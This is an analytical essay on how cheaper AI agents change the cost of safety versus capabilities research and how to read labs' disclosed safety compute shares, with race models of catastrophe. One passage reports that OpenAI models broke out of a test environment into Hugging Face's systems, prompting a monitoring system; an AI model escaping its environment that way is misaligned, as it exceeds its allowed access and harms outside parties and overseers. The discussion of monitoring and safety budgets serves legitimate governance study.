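Let a be the share of a study's cost that goes on agent inference, and suppose the price of that inference falls k-fold. If the study still needs the same amount of everything else, its new cost as a fraction of the old one is

(1 − a) + a/k

If agents became ten times cheaper, a hypothetical study with 80 percent of its cost in agents would cost 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of what it did before, so the same money would buy 3.6 times as many such studies. If agents were only 10 percent of the cost, the study would still cost 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91 of what it did, and the same money would buy only 1.1 times as many.

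Even if agents were free, the cost wouldn't fall below 1 − a. Later price falls also help less than earlier ones. After the tenfold fall, agents make up only 29 percent of the first study's cost, so another tenfold fall would reduce that cost only from 0.28 to 0.21.

No lab has published the value of *a* for its research as a whole. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, looked for data on how much of labs' research spending goes to inference and found almost none. They quote OpenAI's statement of July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100 percent, so it must have started at 1 percent or less, but the growth figure doesn't show whether it had reached 5 percent or 50 percent by July.

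### How much capabilities research spends on experiments

Compute was already the larger part of a lab's research spending before agents arrived. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that compute takes 59 to 75 percent of research spending and people take the rest. If agents had taken over all the human work at the same total cost, their share of spending, *a*, would be about a third, and a tenfold fall in their price would cut the cost of research to 0.70 of its previous level.

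Most of that compute goes to experiments, according to the figures from Denain and Wu. OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, only about $500 million of it on final training runs. The other $4.5 billion is an upper limit on spending on experiments, because it also covered synthetic data and unreleased models. It probably also overstates how much computing was done, since chips sit idle more often between experiments than during a final run.

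The OpenAI total is uncertain because Epoch AI worked from press reports of documents that investors saw in September 2024. Those documents included projections for the rest of the year, and Epoch AI had to assume that OpenAI was spreading one item over two years. Budgets have also grown a lot since then. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure was almost $10 billion for July to September 2026 alone.

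The Allen Institute for AI, a smaller developer, has measured the split directly. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) recorded the chip time used for Olmo 3, the institute's family of open models. Development, meaning searches for good settings, comparisons and failed runs, took 82 percent of the 8.34 million chip-hours, compared with about half for the institute's earlier models. Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the extra stages in modern training, each of which brings its own choices to test.

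A few very large runs can account for much of the compute. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) examines the development of a model called Moshi. About 42 percent of the runs each used less than a day on one chip, and together they used a negligible share of the compute. In pretraining, runs of more than five chip-years used 43 percent of the compute. An agent that writes and debugs hundreds of small tests therefore barely changes a lab's spending on chips, unless those tests let the lab skip some of the large runs.

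### When agents can stand in for chips

Skipping large runs could save a lot of compute. If better planning had let the Olmo team do half as much development, the whole project would have needed 4.9 million chip-hours instead of 8.3 million. The simple formula leaves out such savings because it assumes a study needs fixed amounts of each input. In practice, a lab can use agents to study old results, design better experiments and stop hopeless ones early.

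Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily a firm can make such swaps. Suppose agent-hours get 1 percent cheaper relative to chip-hours. If the lab responds by using 1 percent more agent-hours per chip-hour, the elasticity is 1. If it can't change the mix at all, the elasticity is 0, as in the formula above. When the elasticity is above 1, agents and chips are substitutes, and the lab spends a larger share of its budget on agents as they get cheaper. When it is below 1, they are complements, and agents' share of the budget falls.

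With a constant elasticity σ, the new cost as a fraction of the old one is

[(1 − a) + a × k^(σ − 1)]^(1/(1 − σ))

and when σ is exactly 1, it is k^(−a). For the same two invented studies and the same tenfold price fall, this gives:

| Elasticity | Cost when agents are 80% of the bill | Cost when agents are 10% of the bill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.79 |
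| 2.58 | 0.11 | 0.38 |

At an elasticity of 2.58, a dollar buys 2.7 times as much chip-heavy research as before, compared with 1.1 times when the mix is fixed. The agent-heavy study still gains at least three times as much in every row. But the two kinds of research may have different elasticities. If safety work had an elasticity of 0 and capabilities work had 2.58, safety would gain 3.6-fold and capabilities 2.7-fold, a much smaller gap.

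### Whether compute limits AI research

Most attempts to estimate this elasticity come from a debate about whether AI could keep speeding up its own development without more chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to compare how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as computing got cheaper relative to wages.

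Whitfill and Wu got two incompatible estimates of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor. Compute per employee rose faster than its relative price fell, which gives an elasticity of 2.58 and makes the two strong substitutes. But the models that labs were trying to improve also got much bigger. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments close to the size of the largest training runs instead of raw compute, the estimate was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. An elasticity of 0 would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

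The data can't settle which is right. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. Getting the fraction wrong wouldn't matter if the true fraction were constant, but at the Allen Institute, development compute rose from about the same as the final training runs to 4.6 times as much. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate is more sensitive to this problem. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now describe the findings as inconclusive.

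Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers how fast research could go with unlimited labor and no more chips than today. If labor and compute matter equally, an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7, which economists have estimated for American manufacturing, caps research at about six times its present speed. At 0.83 the cap is about 30 times, and at 1 there is no cap. Forethought finds a cap below 10 times implausible because agents could improve every part of the process and learn more from small experiments, so it considers an elasticity between 0.83 and 1 most likely. That range is a judgment rather than a measurement, and Forethought presents the paper as a rough research note.

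Its best evidence is historical. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so researchers could run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet progress in algorithms didn't slow. This is hard to reconcile with an elasticity of 0, but it is consistent with an elasticity somewhat below 1, because the number of researchers grew over the same period.

Researchers also disagree about how large an experiment has to be. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that the biggest algorithmic advances of the past needed a lot of compute. A commenter on the LessWrong version replied that researchers originally found the three largest, including the transformer design behind today's language models, in experiments that used the equivalent of about an hour on one H100. According to the commenter, a small test only has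 to show which ideas will work at scale, even if the gain at small scale is modest. That seems right, but all three examples are known successes, and nobody has counted the ideas that did well in tests of that size and then failed in a large run.

Past data may never show which kind of research gains more when agents get cheaper. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that software and compute grew together, so a gain that looks like better software may have depended on the extra compute. Researchers raised compute as a possible constraint in 11 of the interviews in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), although some of them expected more scaling to deal with it.

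Chips remain very important even if the elasticity is 1. If compute makes up two thirds of research spending, which is Ho and Whitfill's central guess, doubling research effort without adding chips would take eight times the labor. Under the formula Tadepalli borrowed from Greenblatt, it would take about 3.5 times the labor.

Ho and Whitfill want labs to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how much each group discovers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version that uses agents instead of people. They also suggest an even cheaper survey, which asks managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. A lab could ask the managers of its safety and capabilities teams the same three questions. The answers would be guesses, but they would at least allow a direct comparison between safety and capabilities research.

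### Whether safety research needs less compute

Anthropic's projects show how much the answer depends on the size of the model. The table covers only machine costs and uses the earlier prices of $4 per agent-hour, $4.47 per H200-hour and $3.99 per H100-hour. The last two rows use invented quantities of agent work.

| Study | Agent inference | Experiment compute | Agents' share | Cost after a tenfold fall |
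|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety: deception in a model with 2 billion parameters | $960 | $720 | 57% | 0.49 |
| Safety: ten failures in a model with 72 billion parameters | $8,100 | $64,400 | 11% | 0.90 |
| Capabilities: training Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model, with ten agents throughout | $54,000 | $5.5 million | 1% | 0.99 |
| Capabilities: tuning a coding assistant's instructions and tools | $80 | $20 | 80% | 0.28 |

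In the deception project, agents cost more than the chips they experimented on. When Chen and colleagues gave each agent eight H100s to work on the 72-billion-parameter model, the agents' share of the cost dropped to about 11 percent. The true figure is probably lower, because agents use fewer tokens while they wait for longer training runs, and the estimate leaves out the cost of running the audits. Although this study is safety research, making agents ten times cheaper would cut its cost by only about a tenth.

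The Olmo 3 row shows a large training experiment. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), it ran on 1,024 H100s and took about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished reasoning model. Ten agents monitoring it day and night would add about 1 percent to the cost. But capabilities research also includes cheap experiments like the one in the last row. An agent can rewrite a coding assistant's instructions or give it a better search tool, then test each version on a few dozen tasks without training anything. This kind of capabilities work gains far more from cheap agents than the larger safety study does.

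Some safety research could need far more compute than either of Anthropic's projects, especially work on the slow-to-appear failures that Chen and colleagues warn about. Suppose such a failure shows up in one of every 50 runs and each run lasts three days. Seeing it about 20 times takes 1,000 runs, or 72,000 hours of a frontier model's work, which costs $288,000 at $4 an hour. Testing ten possible fixes just as thoroughly would cost another $2.9 million. A research agent that spent 100 hours inventing the fixes would add $400.

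Whether cheaper agents also make it cheaper to run the model under test depends on why they got cheaper. Better chips or more efficient software would lower both costs, so nearly the whole study would become cheaper. Giving the research to a smaller model would hardly change the cost of running the model under test, because the lab still has to test its newest one. In the cost formula, *a* should therefore include every part of the study whose price falls.

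The same correction applies to capabilities research. When a model learns to reason through reinforcement learning, it writes long answers to practice problems and learns from the correct ones. Morrison and colleagues found that generating these answers used 87 percent of the energy in the later training specific to Olmo 3's larger reasoning model. They describe this work as functionally identical to serving a model to users. A general fall in the price of inference would therefore also make some of the most compute-intensive capabilities experiments cheaper.

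Agents may also be better at one kind of research than the other. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will speed up tenfold before safety research does, mainly because they have clearer feedback and rely more on engineering. The forecast is based on about a week's thinking and a very uncertain model, but the mechanism is plausible. When agents get better at a job, the effective price of having it done falls further. If that price fell tenfold in capabilities research, where agents are 30 percent of the cost, but only twofold in safety research, where they are 50 percent, total costs would fall to 0.73 and 0.75 of their original levels, and safety research would no longer gain more than capabilities research.

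The claim that safety needs less compute is therefore reasonable for studies of small models but less reliable for other safety research. A lab would do better to estimate agents' share of the cost of each large project than to assume one figure for safety and another for capabilities.

### Why a productivity gain does not settle the budget

Suppose a lab spends $1 million a year on 100 safety studies at $10,000 each, and the cost of a study then falls to $2,800. The lab can now buy 3.6 times as much safety research per dollar. This doesn't imply that the lab should spend either more or less on safety.

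The lab should keep buying studies as long as the next one is worth more than $2,800. If 500 studies are worth that much, it should buy them all and raise its spending to $1.4 million. If only 200 are, its spending should fall to $560,000, although it would still be doing twice as much safety research as before. Spending would stay about the same at 357 studies. The right budget therefore depends on how many useful studies were too expensive at the old price. Wen and colleagues think alignment has more promising directions than people to pursue them, which suggests that many studies would be worth buying, provided the lab has enough experts to check the results.

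A lab with a fixed safety target would behave differently. If it only wants the results of the original 100 studies, it can get them for $280,000 and spend the other $720,000 elsewhere. A limit on risk, such as the ceilings that *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers, can have this effect, because a lab that meets the limit for less money isn't obliged to spend the savings on safety. But staying under the same ceiling may take more research as models become more capable. If it takes four times as many studies, the lab would spend $1.12 million, slightly more than before agents got cheaper.

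The safety share also depends on what the lab spends on capabilities, so it can fall even as the lab does more safety research. Suppose safety spending rises from $1 million to $1.4 million while capabilities spending doubles from $19 million to $38 million. The safety share falls from 5 percent to 3.6 percent, even though the lab is doing five times as many safety studies. If a lab holds the share and the total budget steady, a tenfold fall in the price of agents would bring it 3.6 times as much safety research if agents make up 80 percent of the cost of that research, but only 1.1 times as much if they make up 10 percent.

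## Reading the safety budgets labs have disclosed

The safety share is also the number that outsiders are most likely to see. The two best-known examples are Anthropic's 6 percent, from September 2026, and the 20 percent that OpenAI promised in 2023. Anthropic's share probably amounts to more chips, even though OpenAI's percentage is more than three times as high.

Before comparing two figures of this kind, a reader should ask the same questions of each:

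- What is it a share of? The total might be research compute, all compute, money or staff.
- What period does it cover?
- Who did the counting?
- Which work counts as safety?
- Has the company already spent the compute, or only promised it?

The answer to the first question can change the figure a great deal. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a standard form for compute disclosures and fill it in for an invented company. This company uses 21 percent of its compute to serve customers, 64 percent for capabilities research, 4 percent for other research and 4 percent for classifiers, which are models that screen for misuse. The other 7 percent sits idle. If all the "other research" is safety research, the company could truthfully publish any of these figures:

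| What the company reports | Calculation | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research as a share of all compute | 4 ÷ 100 | 4% |
| Safety research as a share of research compute | 4 ÷ 68 | 6% |
| Safety research and classifiers as a share of all compute | 8 ÷ 100 | 8% |
| Safety research and classifiers as a share of everything except customers and idle chips | 8 ÷ 72 | 11% |

A lab that discloses safety's share of compute also needs to state the unit, because chips differ in speed. Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and according to figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Amazon's Trainium2 does about two thirds as many operations per second as Nvidia's H100. Suppose a lab's safety researchers use 6 of every 100 chip-hours, all on Trainium2, while everyone else uses H100s. Safety then gets 6 percent of the chip-hours but only about 4 percent of the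 computing.

### Anthropic's 6 percent

Anthropic estimated that safety research used about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute from July 13 to 20, 2026. That total excludes compute for customers. The company published the estimate on September 17, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for leading labs to coordinate a slowdown. The estimate is more informative than a promise because it covers compute already used, but Anthropic produced it itself.

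The fullest press account of the method is *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic calls the estimate conservative because it did not count work that improves both safety and capabilities as safety research, and because it left out a separate pool of compute that runs its safety classifiers.

The figure is a conservative measure of everything Anthropic does for safety, because it leaves out mixed work. But leaving that work out is right for judging whether safety is gaining on capabilities, since mixed work advances both. Dean and Larsen draw the same line, counting any research that makes models more capable as capabilities research, even if it also makes them safer. A lab that sorted its research by purpose would include some of the mixed work and report a higher safety share for the same projects.

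A safety share measured over one week can change just because a large training run starts or ends. Suppose safety research uses 6 of a lab's 100 units of research compute, and then a training run that used 30 units ends and its chips go to customers. The safety share rises to 8.6 percent (6 of 70), although the lab is doing no more safety research than before. When a new run starts, the share falls again. A quarterly average would smooth out most of this. Anthropic also expects its numbers to change if labs coordinate a slowdown, so a later rise in the share could come from less capabilities research as well as from more safety research.

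Safety's share of compute can also understate the effort that goes into it, because it leaves out spending on staff. Anthropic points out, according to IT之家, that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models. Ho and Whitfill guessed that before agents, roughly a third of research spending went to staff and two thirds to compute. If a lab with that split devoted a quarter of its staff spending and 6 percent of its compute to safety, safety would receive about 12 percent of its research budget. Knowing how Anthropic actually divides its staff spending would therefore help in interpreting the 6 percent figure.

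*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". Total compute can be checked against chips, electricity use and invoices, but the split between safety and capabilities is harder to verify, as Gan noted. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor these metrics.

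### What the 12 percent measures

Anthropic published a second figure for the same week, about 12 percent, and press accounts disagree about what it measures. IT之家 describes it as safety's share of the research done by AI, while EconoTimes describes it as the share of all research and development compute that went to AI-driven research, whether for safety or capabilities. IT之家's account deserves somewhat more weight because it is more detailed and appeared within a day of the disclosure, but the figure is worth checking against Anthropic's own wording before using it.

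The two figures should not be added to get 18 percent, because they can overlap on either reading. A safety experiment run by agents is both safety research and AI-driven research. If EconoTimes is right, the overlap could be anything from zero to the full 6 percent, and nothing about safety can be inferred from the 12 percent.

If IT之家 is right, the 12 percent of agents' compute that went to safety is twice safety's 6 percent share of all research compute. Agents also can't have used more than half of research compute, because their safety work alone would then have exceeded the total for safety. If they used a fifth, their safety work would take 2.4 percent of research compute, or 40 percent of all safety compute, and safety would get only 4.5 percent of the compute for research that people still led.

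A higher safety share for research led by agents than for research led by people could mean that agents suit safety research especially well, but it could also result from how Anthropic counts its largest training runs. These runs use enormous amounts of compute and are nearly all capabilities work. If Anthropic counts them as research led by people, they lower the safety share of that category and make the agents' share look high by comparison. Comparing the shares without the largest runs would help to tell the two explanations apart.

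On either reading, the 12 percent is a share of compute in July, so it isn't comparable with the 26 percent of model-building work that Claude led in August 2026. Anthropic derived that share of work from about 15,000 tasks in its internal records, and a task that takes an agent all day may use very little compute.

### Converting a share of research into a share of everything

To compare Anthropic's figure with one that covers all compute, a reader has to multiply it by the fraction of compute that goes to research:

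safety's share of all compute = safety's share of research compute × research's share of all compute

If research takes half of all compute, then 6 percent of research compute is 3 percent of the total. The assumption of half comes from Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between research and customers, and Anthropic may divide its compute differently.

Epoch AI notes that most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and training. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute that year, including about $2.7 billion on inference, which leaves roughly 60 percent for research and training. At that fraction, 6 percent of research compute would be 3.6 percent of total compute spending.

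By the summer of 2026, Anthropic's business had changed too much for the 2025 fraction to be reliable. Parekh (2026) calculates in *AI*, a newsletter post on Anthropic's stock-market filing, that compute and infrastructure cost the company $2.51 per dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Inference alone cost about 60 cents per dollar of revenue in 2025 as a whole. At that rate, it would have cost more than the entire compute bill in the second quarter of 2026, so inference must have become cheaper relative to revenue, though it is unclear by how much. If it fell to 30 cents, research got about 38 percent of spending and the converted safety share is 2.3 percent. If it fell to 20 cents, research got 58 percent and the share is 3.5 percent.

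So 3 percent is a reasonable central estimate, though it could be off by perhaps half a point or more in either direction even if the 6 percent is correct. It is lower than the 5 percent used in Gan's model for a lab at full speed. The gap looks similar when both are expressed as shares of research compute alone. Gan's model allocates 5 percent of all compute to safety and 50 percent to capabilities, so safety gets 9 percent of research compute.

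Three percent of Anthropic's compute comes to about $23 million a week at the company's third-quarter spending of nearly $10 billion. That would pay for about 8,000 projects like the deception study, at the $2,880 each estimated earlier. Most of Anthropic's safety compute must therefore go to something more expensive than agents experimenting on tiny models.

The total has grown quickly. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent just $433 million in 2023. If a lab's total compute quadruples every year, the lab could halve the share that goes to safety each year and still double its safety compute.

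### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to this effort over the next four years.

This was a promise of a share of the compute that OpenAI had secured for all purposes by July 2023, and it did not cover chips the company would obtain later. OpenAI also defined safety more narrowly than Anthropic did, because it described the effort as additional to its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT.

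"Over the next four years" could mean that OpenAI planned to set aside a fifth of its 2023 chips for the whole period, or that it planned to spread a fixed amount of computing, such as one year's use of that fifth, over the four years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023. If we use that figure for the compute it had secured by July, the first reading implies about 20,600 H100s for all four years, and the one-year example implies an average of about 5,150.

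| End of year | OpenAI's compute, in H100s | 20,600 H100s as a share | 5,150 H100s as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 103,000 | 20% | 5% |
| 2024 | 386,000 | 5.3% | 1.3% |
| 2025 | 1,743,000 | 1.2% | 0.3% |

The starting figure is rough. OpenAI may have had fewer chips in July 2023, since it was adding them in the second half of that year, but "secured" could also include chips it had ordered but not yet received. Even if the true base was three times as large, the more generous interpretation would come to less than 4 percent of OpenAI's compute by the end of 2025. OpenAI could therefore have kept its word while providing far less than the fifth of its compute that it seemed to promise.

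Anthropic's 6 percent looks large beside OpenAI's promise. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025, and 3 percent of those is about 36,000. That is over 70 percent more than the 20,600 that OpenAI's promise might have amounted to, although Anthropic was using them three years later, on larger models that take more compute to study.

Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that the Superalignment team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI disbanded the team that month. *Fortune* then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team never got close to the promised 20 percent of compute.

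These accounts cover only the first ten months, and the four years do not end until July 2027. OpenAI could still make up the difference through other teams, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether it had, because the company set no yearly amounts and named no one to measure the compute used. A better promise would have stated a number of chip-hours for each year, or a share of the company's current compute, and a date for publishing the result.

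### The 20 percent overhead for monitoring

Another 20 percent figure, unrelated to the 2023 promise, appeared in August 2026. OpenAI had begun running a new monitoring system on its riskiest work after its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the system increases the compute used by the work it covers by about 20 percent.

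The total here is therefore the monitored work, not OpenAI's research compute and not all its compute. If the system covers a fraction c of what the company was already running, monitoring takes this share of the new total:

0.2c ÷ (1 + 0.2c)

If OpenAI monitors a tenth of its work, the overhead amounts to a safety share of 2 percent. The share rises to 4.8 percent if it monitors a quarter, and reaches 16.7 percent only if it monitors everything. Nobody can convert the overhead into a safety share without knowing c, the fraction of work that is monitored.

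Monitoring also differs from safety research because it can stop a model from doing harm today but doesn't by itself teach anyone how to build a safer one. Dean and Larsen therefore give monitoring its own category in their proposal for how companies should log compute. Combining the two can make a research budget look much larger than it is. If a company spends 3 percent of its compute on safety research and then starts monitoring a quarter of its work at OpenAI's rate, the combined share rises to 7.6 percent, while the research share falls to 2.9 percent because total compute has grown.

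Anthropic also monitors its agents. IT之家 reports that one of Anthropic's systems checks actions before an agent takes them, and that it blocked about 0.002 percent of the more than one billion agent decisions Anthropic analyzed from August 2026. That figure is a share of decisions, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's 20 percent, which measures compute use.

OpenAI's other precautions that month held back its work in ways that no safety share would capture. Constantin reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. A company that pauses loses mostly time, and some of its chips do other work in the meantime, so it can give up a great deal for safety and have almost nothing to report as "safety compute".

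### Company filings

Anthropic's October 26, 2026 filing to sell shares is a stronger source for total spending than a blog post, because securities law penalizes false statements to investors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives that figure for the first half of 2026, when revenue was $16.3 billion. The figure combines serving customers with research, so the share spent on safety can't be calculated from it.

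The filing also contains commitments to buy compute in later years, which count as promises rather than spending. Parekh puts their total at about $800 billion, including about $161 billion in five-year leases for Google's chips. Forlini's article gave at least $542 billion, presumably because it counted fewer agreements. Neither total is a research budget, so dividing a year's safety spending by either would give a tiny, meaningless percentage.

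Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation. It must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. That duty doesn't set a percentage for safety spending, so a company could cite it to defend a share of 3 percent or 30 percent.

Companies emphasize different things to different readers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the document plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic argued for a coordinated slowdown in September and was selling shares six weeks later. A company benefits from looking careful when it argues for a slowdown and from looking profitable when it sells shares, so a reader should prefer figures that it reports the same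 way in both settings. Dean and Larsen suggest moving compute disclosures into financial reports as soon as possible, since companies would face real liability for errors there.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese labs

Epoch AI estimates total compute for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX), but not the share used for safety. Its central estimates for the end of 2025 are the equivalent of 1.58 million H100s at Google DeepMind, 996,000 at Meta's AI lab and 615,000 at xAI. The comparison includes no Chinese lab. Denain and Wu's figures for Z.ai and MiniMax divide research spending into final training runs and everything else, and safety research could be in either category.

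Even a lab's total compute is uncertain when the lab is part of a larger company. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for Google DeepMind runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100s, partly because it is hard to tell how much of the lab's work supports Google's ordinary products. If Google DeepMind announced that it used 50,000 H100s for safety, that could be 2 to 5 percent of its total, so it would also have to publish the total for readers to calculate the share.

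Accounting differences also affect comparisons between OpenAI and Anthropic. Cloud companies sell access to both companies' models and run them in their own data centers. Epoch AI explains that Anthropic pays for that compute while OpenAI, before 2026, did not, and that including it can change a lab's total by 10 to 25 percent. Two labs with identical safety research could therefore report different shares of "all compute". Shares of research compute avoid this problem, which is a good reason to use them when comparing labs.

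### Why counting publications is a weak substitute

Publications are a tempting substitute for spending figures because anyone can count them. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. A language model used each title to estimate the probability that the work was about safety. The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic, though the three companies' uncertainty ranges overlapped or nearly did.

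Finke doubts that this measures what people want to know, and the replies to the post give good reasons to agree. Labs rarely publish research that would help a rival build a better model, but they publish much of their safety work. Suppose a lab has 900 capabilities projects and 100 safety projects, and publishes 50 of each. Half of its papers would be about safety, but only a tenth of its projects.

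Other errors push the figure down. Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate alignment site that Finke's program did not search, which could account for part of the apparent decline. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science that has little to do with language models, and each of those papers lowers its safety share without reducing the amount of safety work. Because there are errors in both directions, readers can't treat the figure as an upper or lower limit.

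The count also gives a short blog post the same weight as a year of work by thirty people, and a title is weak evidence of a project's purpose. A reader could equally well classify OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, as safety or capabilities. Weighting papers by their number of authors, as Finke suggests, would bring the measure closer to staff time but no closer to compute. Cheap research agents will probably weaken the link between paper counts and spending further, now that a lab can produce a small safety study for a few thousand dollars.

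## Choosing the split and deciding where safety compute comes from

Anthropic's 6 percent measures what one lab spends, not what a lab should spend. The standard economic rule is to move compute into safety research until the last unit there is worth as much as the last unit anywhere else. Applying that rule requires putting a value on lower risk, and a company racing its rivals has reasons to set that value too low.

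### Equal returns on the last unit

Suppose a lab has 1,000 spare chip-hours. The best study on the safety team's waiting list would be worth $9,000, the best capabilities experiment would be worth $6,000, and customers would pay $5,000 for the chip-hours. The chips should go to the safety study. The next safety study on the list will usually be worth less, and once it is worth less than $6,000, spare chips should go to capabilities research. Economists call this the rule of equal marginal returns.

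Judging a search by its average returns can lead to overfunding it. Most of the gains in Anthropic's August project came early in the runs, so a manager who looked only at the average would keep funding the search after it had nearly stopped improving.

The rule can lead to unequal shares. In Gan's model of a lab's compute, doubling the benefit from a use takes about four times the compute, so each use should get compute in proportion to the square of its value. If the same amount of compute is twice as valuable in capabilities research as in safety research or serving customers, capabilities research should get two thirds of the total and the other two should get one sixth each.

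By the same arithmetic, cheap agents could shift compute from customers to research. Suppose they make both kinds of research 50 percent more valuable and leave the value of serving customers unchanged. Capabilities research should then get 73 percent of the compute, safety research 18 percent and customers 8 percent. Customers get half as much compute as before, but safety still gets a fifth of all research compute.

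The hard part of choosing the split is valuing safety in the same units as revenue. Suppose a study lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one in a billion. If the catastrophe would destroy a company worth $1 trillion, the study is worth $1,000 to the company's owners. If it would also kill everyone in the United States, the study is worth about $3.4 million, counting those lives at $10 million each. US agencies routinely use that value, and *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses it too.

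### Why a lab in a race chooses less safety

Even a company with no rivals would have reason to ignore most of that $3.4 million, because the harm falls on other people. Competition gives it another reason to underspend on safety, since a lab that slows down to be careful may lose its lead.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares the two with a model of three equal labs. Each lab keeps safety at 5 percent of its compute and chooses how much to put into capabilities research. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, and labs that arrive earlier are more likely to win a commercial prize.

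If the labs set one common pace to maximize their joint profits, they would accept another month of delay whenever it cut the total of the monthly risks by at least 0.25 percentage points, which is just enough to cover the cost of waiting. A racing lab would need a cut of 8.3 points to accept the same delay. About 0.5 points of the difference arise because the racing lab ignores the danger to the other two labs, and 7.5 because it hopes to take the prize from them. Neither figure includes harm to the public, so even the common pace would be too fast for society.

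In this race, the labs put 50 percent of their compute into capabilities research and reach models better than top human experts in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. If they could agree on a common pace that delayed those models by no more than a year, they would put 7.7 percent into capabilities research and the probability would fall to 47 percent. Gan set the strength of the competition so that the labs would choose 50 percent, so the model isn't evidence of how hard real labs race.

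*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share into speed. With enough firms, they keep racing even though they expect a net loss from succeeding. UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three economists work, explains that a firm that drops out still suffers if a rival causes a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

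Cheap agents are much like a gift of extra resources to every firm. In the model, extra resources always bring powerful AI sooner. With only a few firms, they also make it safer, because the firms can put more into both speed and safety. Above a critical number of firms, extra resources make it more dangerous. Whether agents help may therefore depend partly on how many labs are in the race.

Limited experimental evidence suggests that fear of falling behind leads people to act less safely. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a race in which a safe move advanced them one step and an unsafe move one and a half. Their unsafe moves depended on their appetite for risk, early habits, the opponent's behavior and fear of falling behind. A laboratory game is weak evidence about companies, but companies face a similar incentive.

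Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can lead firms to delay a product as well as rush it, because waiting lets a rival's experience reveal the dangers first. This applies better to releasing a model than to research, where a firm that waits learns less about what its rival has found.

Economists disagree about whether one lab's caution slows its rivals. According to UChicago Harris, a firm that credibly commits to more safety should lead its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model of the race, rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with the rest of their business and speed up if it is small. At the central settings, they don't respond to a small cut. A lab that raises its own safety share can therefore count on the research it pays for, but not on rivals doing the same.

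### How the allocation model works

Gan's other model leaves out the rivals. It describes one lab, and a regulator who chooses how the lab divides its compute among capabilities research (x), safety research (s) and customers (i):

x + s + i = 1

The starting shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent. Capability then grows at this rate:

growth in capability = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

- **F** is the capability of the lab's best model. It runs from 0, when the model can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, when it outperforms top human experts in every field.
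- **K** is the lab's total compute, which doubles every six months, so xK is the compute that goes to capabilities research.
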